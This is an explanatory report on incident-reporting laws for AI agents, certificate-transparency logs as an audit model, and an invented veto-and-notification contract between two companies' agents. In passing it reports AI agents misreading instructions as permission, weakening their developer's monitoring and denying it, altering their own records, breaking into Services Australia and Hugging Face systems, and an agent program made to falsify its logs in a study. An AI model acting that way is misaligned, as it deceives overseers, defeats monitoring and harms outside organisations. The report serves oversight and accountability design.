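Software separate from the sales agent can send the notice instead. In the server purchase, the seller's shipping system could notify the buyer whenever it prints a label for a flagged order, regardless of what the agent reports. The agent should be technically unable to change that system or its settings. Instructing the agent not to change them is a weaker protection, because the agents in October misread ordinary instructions as permission.

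The shipping system can show that the order left the warehouse and when, but not why the agent disregarded the flag. The reason has to come from the agent or from a person who approved the shipment. If it comes from the agent, the notice should label it as the agent's explanation so that the buyer does not mistake it for a verified fact.

This arrangement protects the buyer against an unreliable agent but does little against a dishonest seller, who could switch the notices off. The buyer can detect some missing notices by counting. If it raised 40 flags and heard the outcome of only 38, it can ask about the other two. Services Australia could not have done this, because it had raised no flags and did not know OpenAI's agent was there.

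### What the laws require in December 2026

Several laws require companies to report AI incidents or data breaches. They differ in what triggers the duty, how quickly the company must act and who receives the report.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the *provider* of an AI system, which develops it and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 26, if a deployer has reason to think that using such a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor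 and the authorities.

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to somebody's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if somebody died, and within two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a widespread infringement. It may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

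These rules do not yet have much practical effect. The EU originally planned to apply its high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the digital omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. It also postpones the deployer's duty to suspend use. It does not formally change the date of Article 73, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed.

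Since August 2025, Article 55 of the act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

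California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

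- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

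New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of an incident is broadly similar to California's, but once developers determine that an incident has occurred, they will have only 72 hours to report it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is older and applies whether or not AI was involved. Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. A hospital might be the controller, and the company that stores its records might be the processor. If a security breach causes personal data to be lost, altered or exposed, Article 33 requires the processor to notify the controller without undue delay. The controller then normally has 72 hours to inform the data protection authority, unless the breach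 is unlikely to put anybody's rights at risk.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, deployers (from December 2027 at the earliest) | A high-risk system appears dangerous | Without undue delay | Provider or distributor, and national authority |
| AI Act, deployers (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Immediately | Provider first, then importer or distributor and authorities |
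| AI Act, providers of high-risk systems (no practical effect yet) | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority |
| AI Act, providers of the most capable models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | State emergency office, or another suitable authority if lives are at risk |
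| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours | New York's financial services department |
| GDPR, processors | Breach of personal data | Without undue delay | Controller |

### Whether the affected organisation has a right to know

Only the GDPR gives a business a direct right to be told that another organisation's security failure has affected its data, and only if the two are already controller and processor. The AI Act imposes similar duties within the supply chain of a high-risk system. A deployer must warn the provider, and a provider that has to correct or withdraw a faulty system must inform the deployers where applicable. In every other case in the table, the report goes to a public authority.

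Under these laws, an outsider harmed by an AI agent has no right to be told. Hugging Face was neither the provider nor the deployer of the agents that attacked it, and OpenAI was not processing data on Hugging Face's behalf. An authority could share a report with the affected organisation, but the organisation cannot rely on this. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so Hugging Face could not obtain one through an ordinary records request.

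The two companies in the server purchase would be in the same position. Their agents deal with each other, but neither company supplies AI to the other or handles personal data for it. If the seller's agent ignores a flag, the buyer has a right to a notice only if their contract provides one.

The AI Act's duty to suspend use is also narrower than a veto. A deployer that suspects a fault must suspend its own use of the system, but it cannot make other deployers stop. The provider and the authorities have to decide whether the problem affects everyone.

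### The deadlines applied to the Medicare breach

Suppose each deadline had applied to the Medicare breach and had started on 12 August, the latest date by which OpenAI had recorded it. A report would then have been due by these dates:

| Deadline | Report due by | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, as in the RAISE Act | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days, as in the EU code for serious cybersecurity breaches | 17 August | 24 |
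| 15 days, as in SB 53 | 27 August | 14 |

Even the longest of these deadlines would have required a report two weeks earlier. But OpenAI probably had no duty to report the breach under any of these laws. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would not apply unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a sufficiently dangerous way. The RAISE Act was not in force. The breach fits the AI Act's definition of a serious incident poorly, the affected agency is outside the EU, and it is doubtful that the act covers a model OpenAI used only internally. The GDPR probably did not require a report either, because OpenAI was not a processor for Services Australia and there was no evidence that its agent had accessed personal data.

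SB 53 comes closer to covering the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, especially the one that denied doing so. The agents that altered their own records in July may also have used deception to get around monitoring. In both cases, the law would require a report only if the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that small falsifications in a test do not meet that standard. A regulator could reply that the same behaviour led to an attack on a real company. Any report would go to the state of California, not to Hugging Face.

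All three deadlines also fail to cover the first 54 days, because they start when the company discovers or establishes the incident. A company that rarely reviews its agents' logs therefore gets more time than one that checks them every day. If OpenAI had found the breach within a week and taken 15 days to report it, Services Australia could have heard by 11 July, two months earlier than it did. If OpenAI had found it in mid-August and reported it within an hour, the agency would still have waited almost eight weeks. Faster detection would have helped more than a shorter reporting deadline. A law can encourage it by requiring companies to monitor their agents as well as report what they find.

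### Australia's planned rules

Australia is now preparing a reporting duty that would cover this kind of incident. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendation covers *misaligned behaviour*, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions, and cyber incidents caused by AI agents. This trigger is much broader than California's because it does not require death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

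The recommendation does not create a duty by itself, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets no reporting rule or start date. The government has also announced binding standards that would require companies developing the most advanced AI to notify it rapidly of such incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce the standards and could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not comply. Legislation is planned for 2027, but the government has not yet said how many hours or days companies would have to notify it, or how large the penalties would be.

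The government is also considering a crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's AI model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, has examined how current criminal and privacy laws may apply when AI gains unauthorised access to data, but it is not clear that the Medicare breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

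OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Their support commits them to little until the details are settled. A duty to report every case of misaligned behaviour could produce a great many reports, while a narrow definition could exclude another breach like the Medicare one. One option is to require an immediate report whenever an agent enters another organisation's system without permission, and to let companies report purely internal misbehaviour in periodic summaries.

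The planned notice would go to the government. That would have suited the Medicare case, because the affected agency is part of the government. Even so, news of the breach took nine days to get from Services Australia to the prime minister's office. A private company in Hugging Face's position would depend on the regulator to pass the warning on. The law could avoid that step by requiring the AI company to inform the regulator and the affected organisation at the same time.

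## Public certificate logs as an audit trail between organisations

Hugging Face had to wait for OpenAI to identify the intruder in Hugging Face's systems, because only OpenAI had the records. Website security also used to depend on private records. After a serious break-in in 2011, the industry began to publish logs that any outsider can check. These website security systems are ordinary software rather than AI, but they show how organisations that don't trust one another can share a record.

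### One wrong approval affects everyone

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a *certificate*, a signed digital document that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. The company that signs it, called a certificate authority or *issuer*, is supposed to check first that the applicant controls the name. Hundreds of companies can issue certificates, and a browser accepts them from every issuer on its maker's list.

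This is single approval, because a certificate for the bank's name works equally well from any issuer on the list, however carefully the bank chose its own. If 100 issuers each had an independent 1% chance per year of wrongly approving a certificate for the bank's name, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An impostor who obtained such a certificate and could intercept customers' traffic could read their passwords.

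### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, including some for government services. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reports the preliminary findings of Fox-IT, the security company that investigated a break-in there.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | Intruders leave their first traces in DigiNotar's systems |
| 10 July | The intruders create a false certificate for Google's websites |
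| 19 July | DigiNotar finds 128 false certificates in a routine check and revokes them |
| 20–29 July | DigiNotar finds and revokes 205 more |
| 4 August | Use of the false Google certificate begins to rise quickly |
| 29 August | The Google certificate becomes public knowledge, and DigiNotar revokes it |

The public learned of the problem 41 days after DigiNotar did, and only because the Chrome browser had warned a user in Iran, who asked about it on a Google forum. By then, users at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate, and somebody had probably been reading their email.

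The investigators counted 531 false certificates, but DigiNotar's own records did not reliably show how many there were. The Google certificate was missing from them, so DigiNotar could not have found it by searching. The intruders had also deleted parts of the logs. When a browser checked whether a certificate was still valid, DigiNotar's system normally returned "good" for any certificate it had no record of. DigiNotar changed that response to "revoked" on 1 September.

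An independent auditor had inspected DigiNotar every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Google could not have learned from a yearly audit about a certificate that intruders created in July and used in August.

### How a public log works

The break-in led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that only grow. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe an experimental revision of it. The usual sequence is:

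1. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer sends a preliminary version to a log.
2. The log returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, which is in effect a signed promise to include the certificate.
3. The issuer puts the timestamp into the finished certificate.
4. The log adds the entry and signs a short summary of its entire contents.
5. A browser that visits the website looks for the timestamp and rejects the certificate if there is none.
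6. Website owners, or services that work for them, read the new entries and look for certificates they did not request.

Many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs, according to *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), an incident report by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs certificate logs.

The browser's check in the fifth step makes the logs nearly complete. Issuers can still make mistakes, but the logs make those mistakes very hard to hide. DigiNotar's intruders could keep a certificate out of DigiNotar's records and still use it. If browsers had required timestamps, the intruders would have had to submit the certificate to public logs first, and Google could have found it there within days.

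### A tree with eight entries

A log could hold billions of entries, so checking it has to be quick. The log therefore arranges hashes, the same kind of short codes that reveal changes to AP2's mandates, in a *Merkle tree*. For a log with eight certificates, the tree looks like this:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h(1–8) |
| Halves | h(1–4), h(5–8) |
| Pairs | h(1–2), h(3–4), h(5–6), h(7–8) |
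| Single certificates | h(1), h(2), h(3), h(4), h(5), h(6), h(7), h(8) |

The log computes the bottom row of hashes from the certificates, and every other hash from the two below it. For example, h(1–2) is the hash of h(1) and h(2) together. Altering certificate 3 changes h(3), h(3–4), h(1–4) and the root. The log signs the root, which is the short summary in the fourth step.

The log proves that it contains certificate 3 by supplying three hashes, h(4), h(1–2) and h(5–8), which together form an *inclusion proof*. The person checking computes h(3) from the certificate, combines it with h(4) to get h(3–4), combines that with h(1–2) to get h(1–4), and combines that with h(5–8) to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. Faking an inclusion proof would require finding different data with the same hash, which is practically impossible with modern hash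 functions.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log has not changed or removed anything. Suppose somebody saved the root, h(1–4), when the log had only four certificates. The log now supplies h(5–8), and hashing the two together should produce the current root. It would not if the log had altered or deleted any of the first four certificates. Other sizes can take a few more hashes. In an example by Laurie and colleagues, the proof for a log that grows from three entries to seven needs four hashes.

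Each time the log doubles, an inclusion proof needs only one more hash. A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes, and one for 2^30 entries (about 1.07 billion) needs 30. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the proof for the larger log is 960 bytes. Without the tree, the checker would need the hashes of all the entries, about 32 gigabytes.

A dishonest log operator could still show one tree to the bank and another to the bank's customers, and each tree would pass its own checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and say users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Observers can reduce the risk by comparing the signed roots they receive, because two different roots for the same number of entries prove the operator has cheated. Requiring timestamps from two logs also helps, since both logs would have to hide the same certificate.

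### The website owner's partial veto

Logs reveal wrong certificates only after an issuer has prepared or issued them. To prevent some of them, a website owner can publish a *CAA record*, which names the issuers that may provide certificates for its domain. *DNS Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) Resource Record* (Hallam-Baker, Stradling and Hoffman-Andrews, 2019) requires every issuer to look for this record before issuing a certificate, and generally to refuse if the record does not name it. The owner can also forbid all issuers. This veto takes little effort because the owner writes the record once and does not have to review each request.

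This check is weak because the issuer performs it itself. If intruders control the issuer's computers, as they did at DigiNotar, they can skip it. Browsers cannot repeat the check, because the owner may have changed the record since the issuer approved the certificate, and the standard forbids browsers to use the record. The owner's veto is therefore only formal, much like OpenAI's say over the model that Microsoft tested in India. The record also offers no protection against mistakes by an issuer that it names.

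The owner can add an address where issuers may report requests that break its rules. The owner would then learn of failed attempts, which could be an early warning of an attack. But Hallam-Baker and colleagues only describe how issuers can send a report and do not require them to send one.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Cloudflare runs a service at the numerical address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina created 12 certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker with one of these certificates who could intercept traffic might have impersonated the service and sent people to false websites. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone did this. The CAA standard is for domain names, so it offered no obvious way to protect a numerical address.

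Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs. Cloudflare did not notice them for more than 18 months, although it runs a service that warns its customers about wrongly issued certificates. It gave three connected reasons. Its monitoring did not raise alerts for numerical addresses. It had too many names and certificates to review them all by hand, and it had not filtered the alerts well enough. It had not turned on alerting for all its domains because so many alerts were irrelevant. This resembles the alert fatigue that drug warnings can cause.

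Outsiders discovered the certificates instead. Somebody posted about one on the website Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received reports directly on 2 and 3 September, but its staff misjudged both. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, then warned a public mailing list that three of the certificates were still valid, and Cloudflare replied within about half an hour. By then, the first report sent directly to Cloudflare had been waiting for almost 31 hours. Like Services Australia, Cloudflare lost time because a message it received did not reach somebody who understood it.

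Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". Most software that uses the 1.1.1.1 service does not require certificates to appear in a log, so it could have accepted Fina's certificates even if no public log had recorded them.

The case shows the difference between a log, which stores information for anyone who looks, and a notice, which brings it to a particular person who is expected to act. Two companies that log their AI agents' decisions therefore need software that reads new entries and alerts a named person to the important ones. If a seller's agents record 5,000 decisions a day and override three flags, the buyer should receive only three alerts. The companies could also log a harmless test override each month and check that the alert arrives. A similar test with a numerical address might have revealed the gap in Cloudflare's monitoring.

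### Withdrawing trust

After a wrong approval, browser makers and other software companies can limit the damage without the issuer's consent. Windows trusted Fina by default, unlike Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products. About nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, Microsoft reported that it was blocking the false certificates. Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

After a more serious failure, a browser maker can stop trusting the issuer altogether. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates (CCDCOE, *DigiNotar (2011)*). Logs had been deleted, so nobody could be sure which certificates were genuine. The decision put DigiNotar out of the certificate business. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the wider disruption.

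Public logs let a browser stop trusting an issuer's new certificates while still accepting its existing ones. In May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would do this to Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary, because both had repeatedly failed to follow the rules or keep promises to improve. Under the policy in Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), Chrome still accepts their certificates if the earliest log timestamp is on or before 31 July 2025. The issuers cannot get around this by backdating a certificate, because the timestamp comes from the log. Existing customers had until their certificates expired to find another issuer.

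Accepting certificates logged before a cutoff date and refusing later ones works if the older certificates are probably sound. It would not have helped with DigiNotar, whose false certificates were already in use. Where the approach is suitable, companies could apply it to a partner's AI agent by honouring orders logged before the cutoff and refusing new ones, so that one failure does not cancel every existing deal.

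### What a log can prove about an AI decision

A log of this kind could prove that a record of an AI agent's decision existed at a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. If a seller's agent logs its reason for overriding a flag, the seller cannot substitute a better reason after the shipment goes wrong.

The log cannot prove that the seller recorded every override. Zhao (2026) proves this formally in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose a seller either overrides two flags and logs both, or overrides three and logs only the same two. The logs are identical, and every hash and signature is valid in both cases. An auditor who sees only the log has to reach the same verdict in each case, and so can never confirm that the log is complete.

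A second record from an independent source can reveal the gap. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway lists four. The auditor still cannot tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because people use the same email account. Disproving a claim takes less evidence than confirming it. One shipment missing from a complete list of permissions disproves the claim that every shipment had permission, but confirming the claim requires evidence about every shipment.

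Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then gave one agent program a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, and made the program falsify its records in 28 runs. In half the runs it left out a reply from the AI model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because the program had falsified the records before adding them to the chain.

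Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between the agent program and the model. By comparing it with the program's record, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Without the ledger, on a different set of altered records, one AI examiner noticed 49% of the alterations and a panel of people noticed 37%. However, the researchers controlled the computer the agents ran on. A company rarely has that access to its partner's agent, so it can compare only the messages and goods that pass between the two companies.

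Companies could also copy browsers and refuse any action that lacks a log entry. In the server purchase, the buyer's warehouse could refuse a delivery unless the seller had logged the decision to ship it. If the seller kept an override out of the log, it would then lose the sale, although the goods would already have been shipped.

Neither method shows that a stated reason is true. Fina told Cloudflare that the certificates were for internal testing and that it had destroyed the keys an attacker would need. The logs showed that the certificates existed, but Cloudflare could not verify either claim. An AI agent's explanation for an override has the same weakness, whether or not it is logged.

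### Keeping business secrets

Certificates suit a public log because websites show them to every visitor anyway. Companies will not want to publish their prices, and a hospital may not publish a patient's prescriptions. These organisations could keep each record private and publish only its hash. They should add a long random number to the record before computing the hash, because a competitor could otherwise try every likely price until the hash matched. The partner also needs its own copy of the record, since the hash is of little use if the publisher has deleted the original.

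In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a more elaborate method called Sello. The service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log. The agent and the company that runs it cannot forge the receipt because they do not have the service's key. Creating a receipt takes only about half a millisecond. Outsiders can still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same permission, so they might work out how often two companies do business.

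Sello also has gaps. If an agent acts without contacting a participating service, no receipt exists. The owner can verify that a log contains a particular receipt but not that a search returned every matching one, so checking for missing receipts would require downloading the whole log or comparing several logs. Services also have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption at zero in 2026.

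### Logs for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

The log for AI agents closest to regular use records their identities. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties each agent to a domain name and logs when an operator registers, renews or withdraws an agent. GoDaddy (2025), the domain name company where Courtney works, opened its version to developers in November 2025.

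Operators must register a new version whenever they change an agent's software. A buyer that has tested its supplier's agent could therefore check whether the supplier has declared a change since the test. The log does not record what the agent decides, and it cannot show that a supplier declared every change.

The same system can run as a public log or one that only a group of partner companies can read. A private log protects secrets better but has fewer people watching it. If one organisation both registers the agents and runs the log, it could forge entries. Courtney and colleagues suggest regularly publishing the log's root on an independent ledger, which would expose later changes to the log but not an entry that was false from the start.

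Other projects log what agents do. *Right to History* applies the design of certificate logs to an agent's actions on its owner's computer, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its records on a blockchain. Both methods can protect a record against later changes, but a partner company still has to find out what the record leaves out.

It is also unclear who should run a log that covers several companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. A marketplace could do this for its buyers and sellers. Two companies whose agents deal with each other directly may have no such operator, and would then have to agree in their contract who is responsible.

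## A veto and notification agreement between two companies, worked through

The following contract and its figures are invented. A producer makes chilled soup, and a distributor stores it and delivers it to supermarkets. At 6 pm the producer's AI agent finds that a cooling machine ran too warm while it handled one batch, so dangerous bacteria may have grown in the soup. The agent flags the batch. The soup is already in the distributor's warehouse, where another AI agent is about to send it out by truck. Retesting the soup in a laboratory would take 12 hours.

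The distributor has the soup, so without an agreement it can ship without the producer's consent. The companies therefore need to decide beforehand when the producer can stop a shipment and what the distributor must do if it ships despite a flag.

### When a hold is worth the delay

Suppose a recall would cost the two companies $5 million in total, not counting the contaminated soup, which they lose either way. Holding the batch for the retest costs $60,000, because the soup loses shelf life and supermarkets charge for late deliveries. We assume for now that the retest is always right and that shipping a contaminated batch always leads to a recall.

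| Chance of contamination | Expected loss from shipping | Cost of holding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $400,000 | $60,000 | Hold |
| 1.2% | $60,000 | $60,000 | Equal |
| 0.5% | $25,000 | $60,000 | Ship and notify |

The threshold is the risk *p* at which both choices cost the same. Solving p × $5,000,000 = $60,000 gives p = 1.2%.

An imperfect retest raises the threshold, because the companies pay for the same delay and get less protection. If the retest detects only 80% of contaminated batches, holding prevents an expected loss of p × 0.8 × $5 million, and the threshold becomes 1.5%. The retest may also wrongly condemn harmless soup. Let *C* be the cost of the delay, *L* the cost of a recall, *s* the share of contaminated batches the retest detects, *f* the share of harmless batches it condemns and *B* the value of a batch. Holding is then the cheaper choice when

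p > (C + fB) ÷ (sL + fB).

With an 80% detection rate, 5% of harmless batches condemned and a batch worth $200,000, the threshold is $70,000 ÷ $4,010,000, or about 1.75%.

Possible injuries lower the threshold, often by much more. The $5 million covers only the companies' own costs. If they value the illness that a contaminated batch would cause at another $15 million, the total harm is $20 million and, with a perfect retest, the threshold falls to 0.3%. They should then hold even the batch with a 0.5% risk. Food safety law may also require a hold regardless of the calculation, and a contract cannot override that requirement.

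The companies also need a reliable estimate of the risk. If laboratories found contamination in eight of 100 earlier batches with a similar fault, 8% is a reasonable figure. Small risks are harder to estimate. One contaminated batch in 200 suggests a risk of 0.5%, but a true rate of nearly 3% is also consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level. Batches that ship without a retest add nothing to the record, so the companies should have the laboratory test a random sample of them too.

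### Where the clauses come from

Much of the agreement follows the controls that Reid and colleagues recommend for organisations whose agents share an environment. Two drafts help with the details. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes an internet standard for passing an AI agent's decisions to people. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci and Lu), an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, discusses how automated systems should use authority that others have given them.

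These proposals largely let the companies decide whose objection is binding, what an override notice contains and who pays. The clauses on those points are inferences, based partly on how card networks, pharmacies and stockbrokers handle similar problems.

| Clause | Rule in the soup example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Ship" means that the truck passes the warehouse gate | Published control |
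| Identity | Agents and duty managers have keys that both companies can verify | Published control |
| Records | Each company signs the log of its own agents' actions | Published control |
| Veto | Either company can stop a batch on three listed grounds | Inference |
| Time limits | 12 hours, with one extension of up to six | Draft standard for the method, inference for the lengths |
| Override notice | The warehouse system sends it before the truck leaves | Inference |
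| Clearance period | Supermarket depots can hold soup until the retest is finished | Published control, adapted to goods |
| Costs | A company that ignores a veto pays for the recall | Inference |
| Joint tests | The companies practise with a dummy batch every month | Published control, inference for the frequency |
| Disputes | An independent expert decides | Published control |

The vocabulary clause prevents misunderstandings like the one over the coffee order, which one side read as bags and the other as crates. The producer may call a batch "released" when it has passed the quality checks, while the distributor uses the word for a batch that has left the warehouse. The distributor's agent could then take "batch not released" to mean that the soup is still waiting for its truck.

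The identity clause stops a stranger from blocking shipments by posing as the producer. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the records in a shared log, with each participant signing its own segment. The producer could still sign a false temperature, so the distributor needs independent evidence, such as a reading from its own thermometer when the soup arrives.

Joint tests can reveal problems that neither company would find by testing its own agent alone. In one test, the producer vetoes a dummy batch and both companies measure how long the warehouse takes to block it. If blocking takes 40 minutes and loading takes 30, the veto will take effect too late, however well each agent works. Other tests could cut the producer's connection or, as Reid and his co-authors recommend, include a deliberately compromised agent.

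### Who can stop a batch

The producer can veto a batch if a temperature reading is outside the agreed limit, a laboratory finds contamination or the label omits an allergen. The distributor has the same right, for example if its own refrigerators fail. A veto must include a signed copy of the reading, the laboratory result or the label. Ordinary software in the warehouse then compares this evidence with the agreed rule. This check is a version of the evidence gate tested on AI reviewers, but it stops an action instead of replacing a decision. The companies should set the temperature limit so that batches outside it have a contamination risk above 1.2%.

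Some good warnings will not meet these conditions. For example, the producer's agent might notice a worrying pattern across three machines that are each within their limits. Such a warning counts as a flag. If the producer estimates the risk at more than 1.2%, the two companies' duty managers discuss it, and if they disagree, the independent expert decides. Below 1.2%, the distributor may ship but must send an override notice.

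The producer's agent can start a veto by itself, but a duty manager at the producer has to confirm it within 30 minutes. A 12-hour delay costs $60,000, or $5,000 an hour, so a false alarm that the manager withdraws costs at most $2,500.

The warehouse gate enforces the veto by staying closed to any truck carrying a blocked batch. The distributor controls the gate and could switch this check off, but only deliberately. Bucci and Lu recommend checking authority at the moment of action, because someone may have withdrawn it since the agent made its plan. The gate should therefore check for a veto when the truck is about to leave, not when the agent books the truck.

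Bucci and Lu also say that a system should refuse an action if it cannot complete the necessary check. In the warehouse, a failure of the producer's computers would then stop every truck. Suppose 20 trucks with one batch each wait two hours, at $5,000 an hour per batch. The delay costs $200,000. If one batch in 2,000 is contaminated, letting all 20 leave has an expected recall cost of only $50,000. It is therefore better to keep blocking the batches that the producer has already flagged and let the others leave, unless the possible injuries are severe enough to outweigh the savings.

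A veto may also arrive just as the truck is leaving. Bucci and Lu call such races unavoidable and advise deciding in advance whether an action in progress may finish. In the example, the gate's clock determines whether the truck left before the veto arrived. If it did, the veto becomes an instruction to turn the truck round.

### What happens if nobody answers

In Sato's draft, software outside the agent controls the waiting period. After the software escalates a decision, it rejects every attempt to change the matter in dispute, but the agent can still read data and make plans. The software contacts a list of people in a fixed order. Each person can approve the action, approve it with conditions, choose a different action, end the agent's session or ask for more time.

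Each person has at least 60 seconds to answer. The software normally contacts the next person when the time runs out, or immediately if it cannot deliver the message. A person can ask for more time only once, and for no longer than the original limit. The organisation must decide in advance what silence means. It can allow automatic approval for some minor actions but never for those it has classed as high-value. If nobody on the list answers, the software suspends the matter by default.

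The soup agreement uses the same method with longer limits. A veto lasts 12 hours, the length of the retest, and the companies can extend it once by up to six hours if the laboratory confirms it needs more time. An 18-hour delay costs $90,000, which is justified only if the risk is above 1.8%. After that, a food safety expert whom both companies chose when they signed the contract must decide.

| Who does not answer | What happens |
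|---|---|
| The distributor, after a veto | The batch stays blocked |
| The producer's duty manager, after the agent's veto | After 30 minutes the expert takes over |
| The laboratory, after the extension | The expert decides on the existing evidence |
| The expert, within an hour | A deputy decides; if the deputy is also silent, the batch stays blocked until both companies agree to release or discard it |
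| The producer, after an override notice | The truck continues, and the distributor phones the next contact |

The second row prevents the producer from keeping a batch blocked by vetoing it and not answering. The batch still does not leave automatically, because the producer's silence does not make the soup safer.

Reid and colleagues recommend naming arbitrators and standards of evidence in advance, because each company may claim that its own agent acted correctly. They acknowledge that such procedures work only at human speed, which is too slow for chilled soup. The expert should therefore rule on the shipment within the hour and leave arguments about money until later.

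Everyone who makes a decision signs it with a private key. In the 10 June 2026 version of the draft, the signature covers the case number, the person, the type of decision and the time, which prevents anyone from reusing an old approval. It does not cover the conditions attached to an approval, so an attacker who could alter the message might remove the condition "keep at the depot until 6 am" and leave the signature valid. The two companies should sign the whole message.

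The draft does not yet specify how to escalate a decision across organisations, which is the main problem for two companies. Sato lists this as an open issue and suggests that one organisation's software might send a signed event to the other's, and the receiving software would continue the escalation. Until somebody specifies this, a distributor could follow the draft and still ignore the producer's pending decision, so the contract has to oblige the distributor to treat a valid veto as its own.

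The draft also has no official standing. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, lets individuals post drafts, and its page for Sato's June draft lists no intended status as a standard. Sato's next version, dated 30 June, expires on 30 December 2026. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), a related proposal for agents to ask people to confirm the agents' actions, expired in April 2026. The companies should copy the rules they want into the contract instead of referring to a draft that may lapse.

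### The override notice

Suppose a second batch has a smaller temperature fault and a 0.5% risk, and the companies have kept the threshold at 1.2%. The producer flags the batch but cannot veto it. The distributor ships it and sends this notice:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Notice and flag numbers | Notice 52, in reply to flag 1093 |
| Action and goods | Shipping batch 418, 9,000 tubs |
| Time and destination | Leaves at 18:40 UTC on 8 December for the northern depot |
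| Who decided | The distributor's duty manager |
| Evidence considered | Temperature record that the producer signed at 18:02 |
| Reason | Estimated risk of 0.5%, below the agreed 1.2% |
| Source of the reason | A person, not an agent's explanation |
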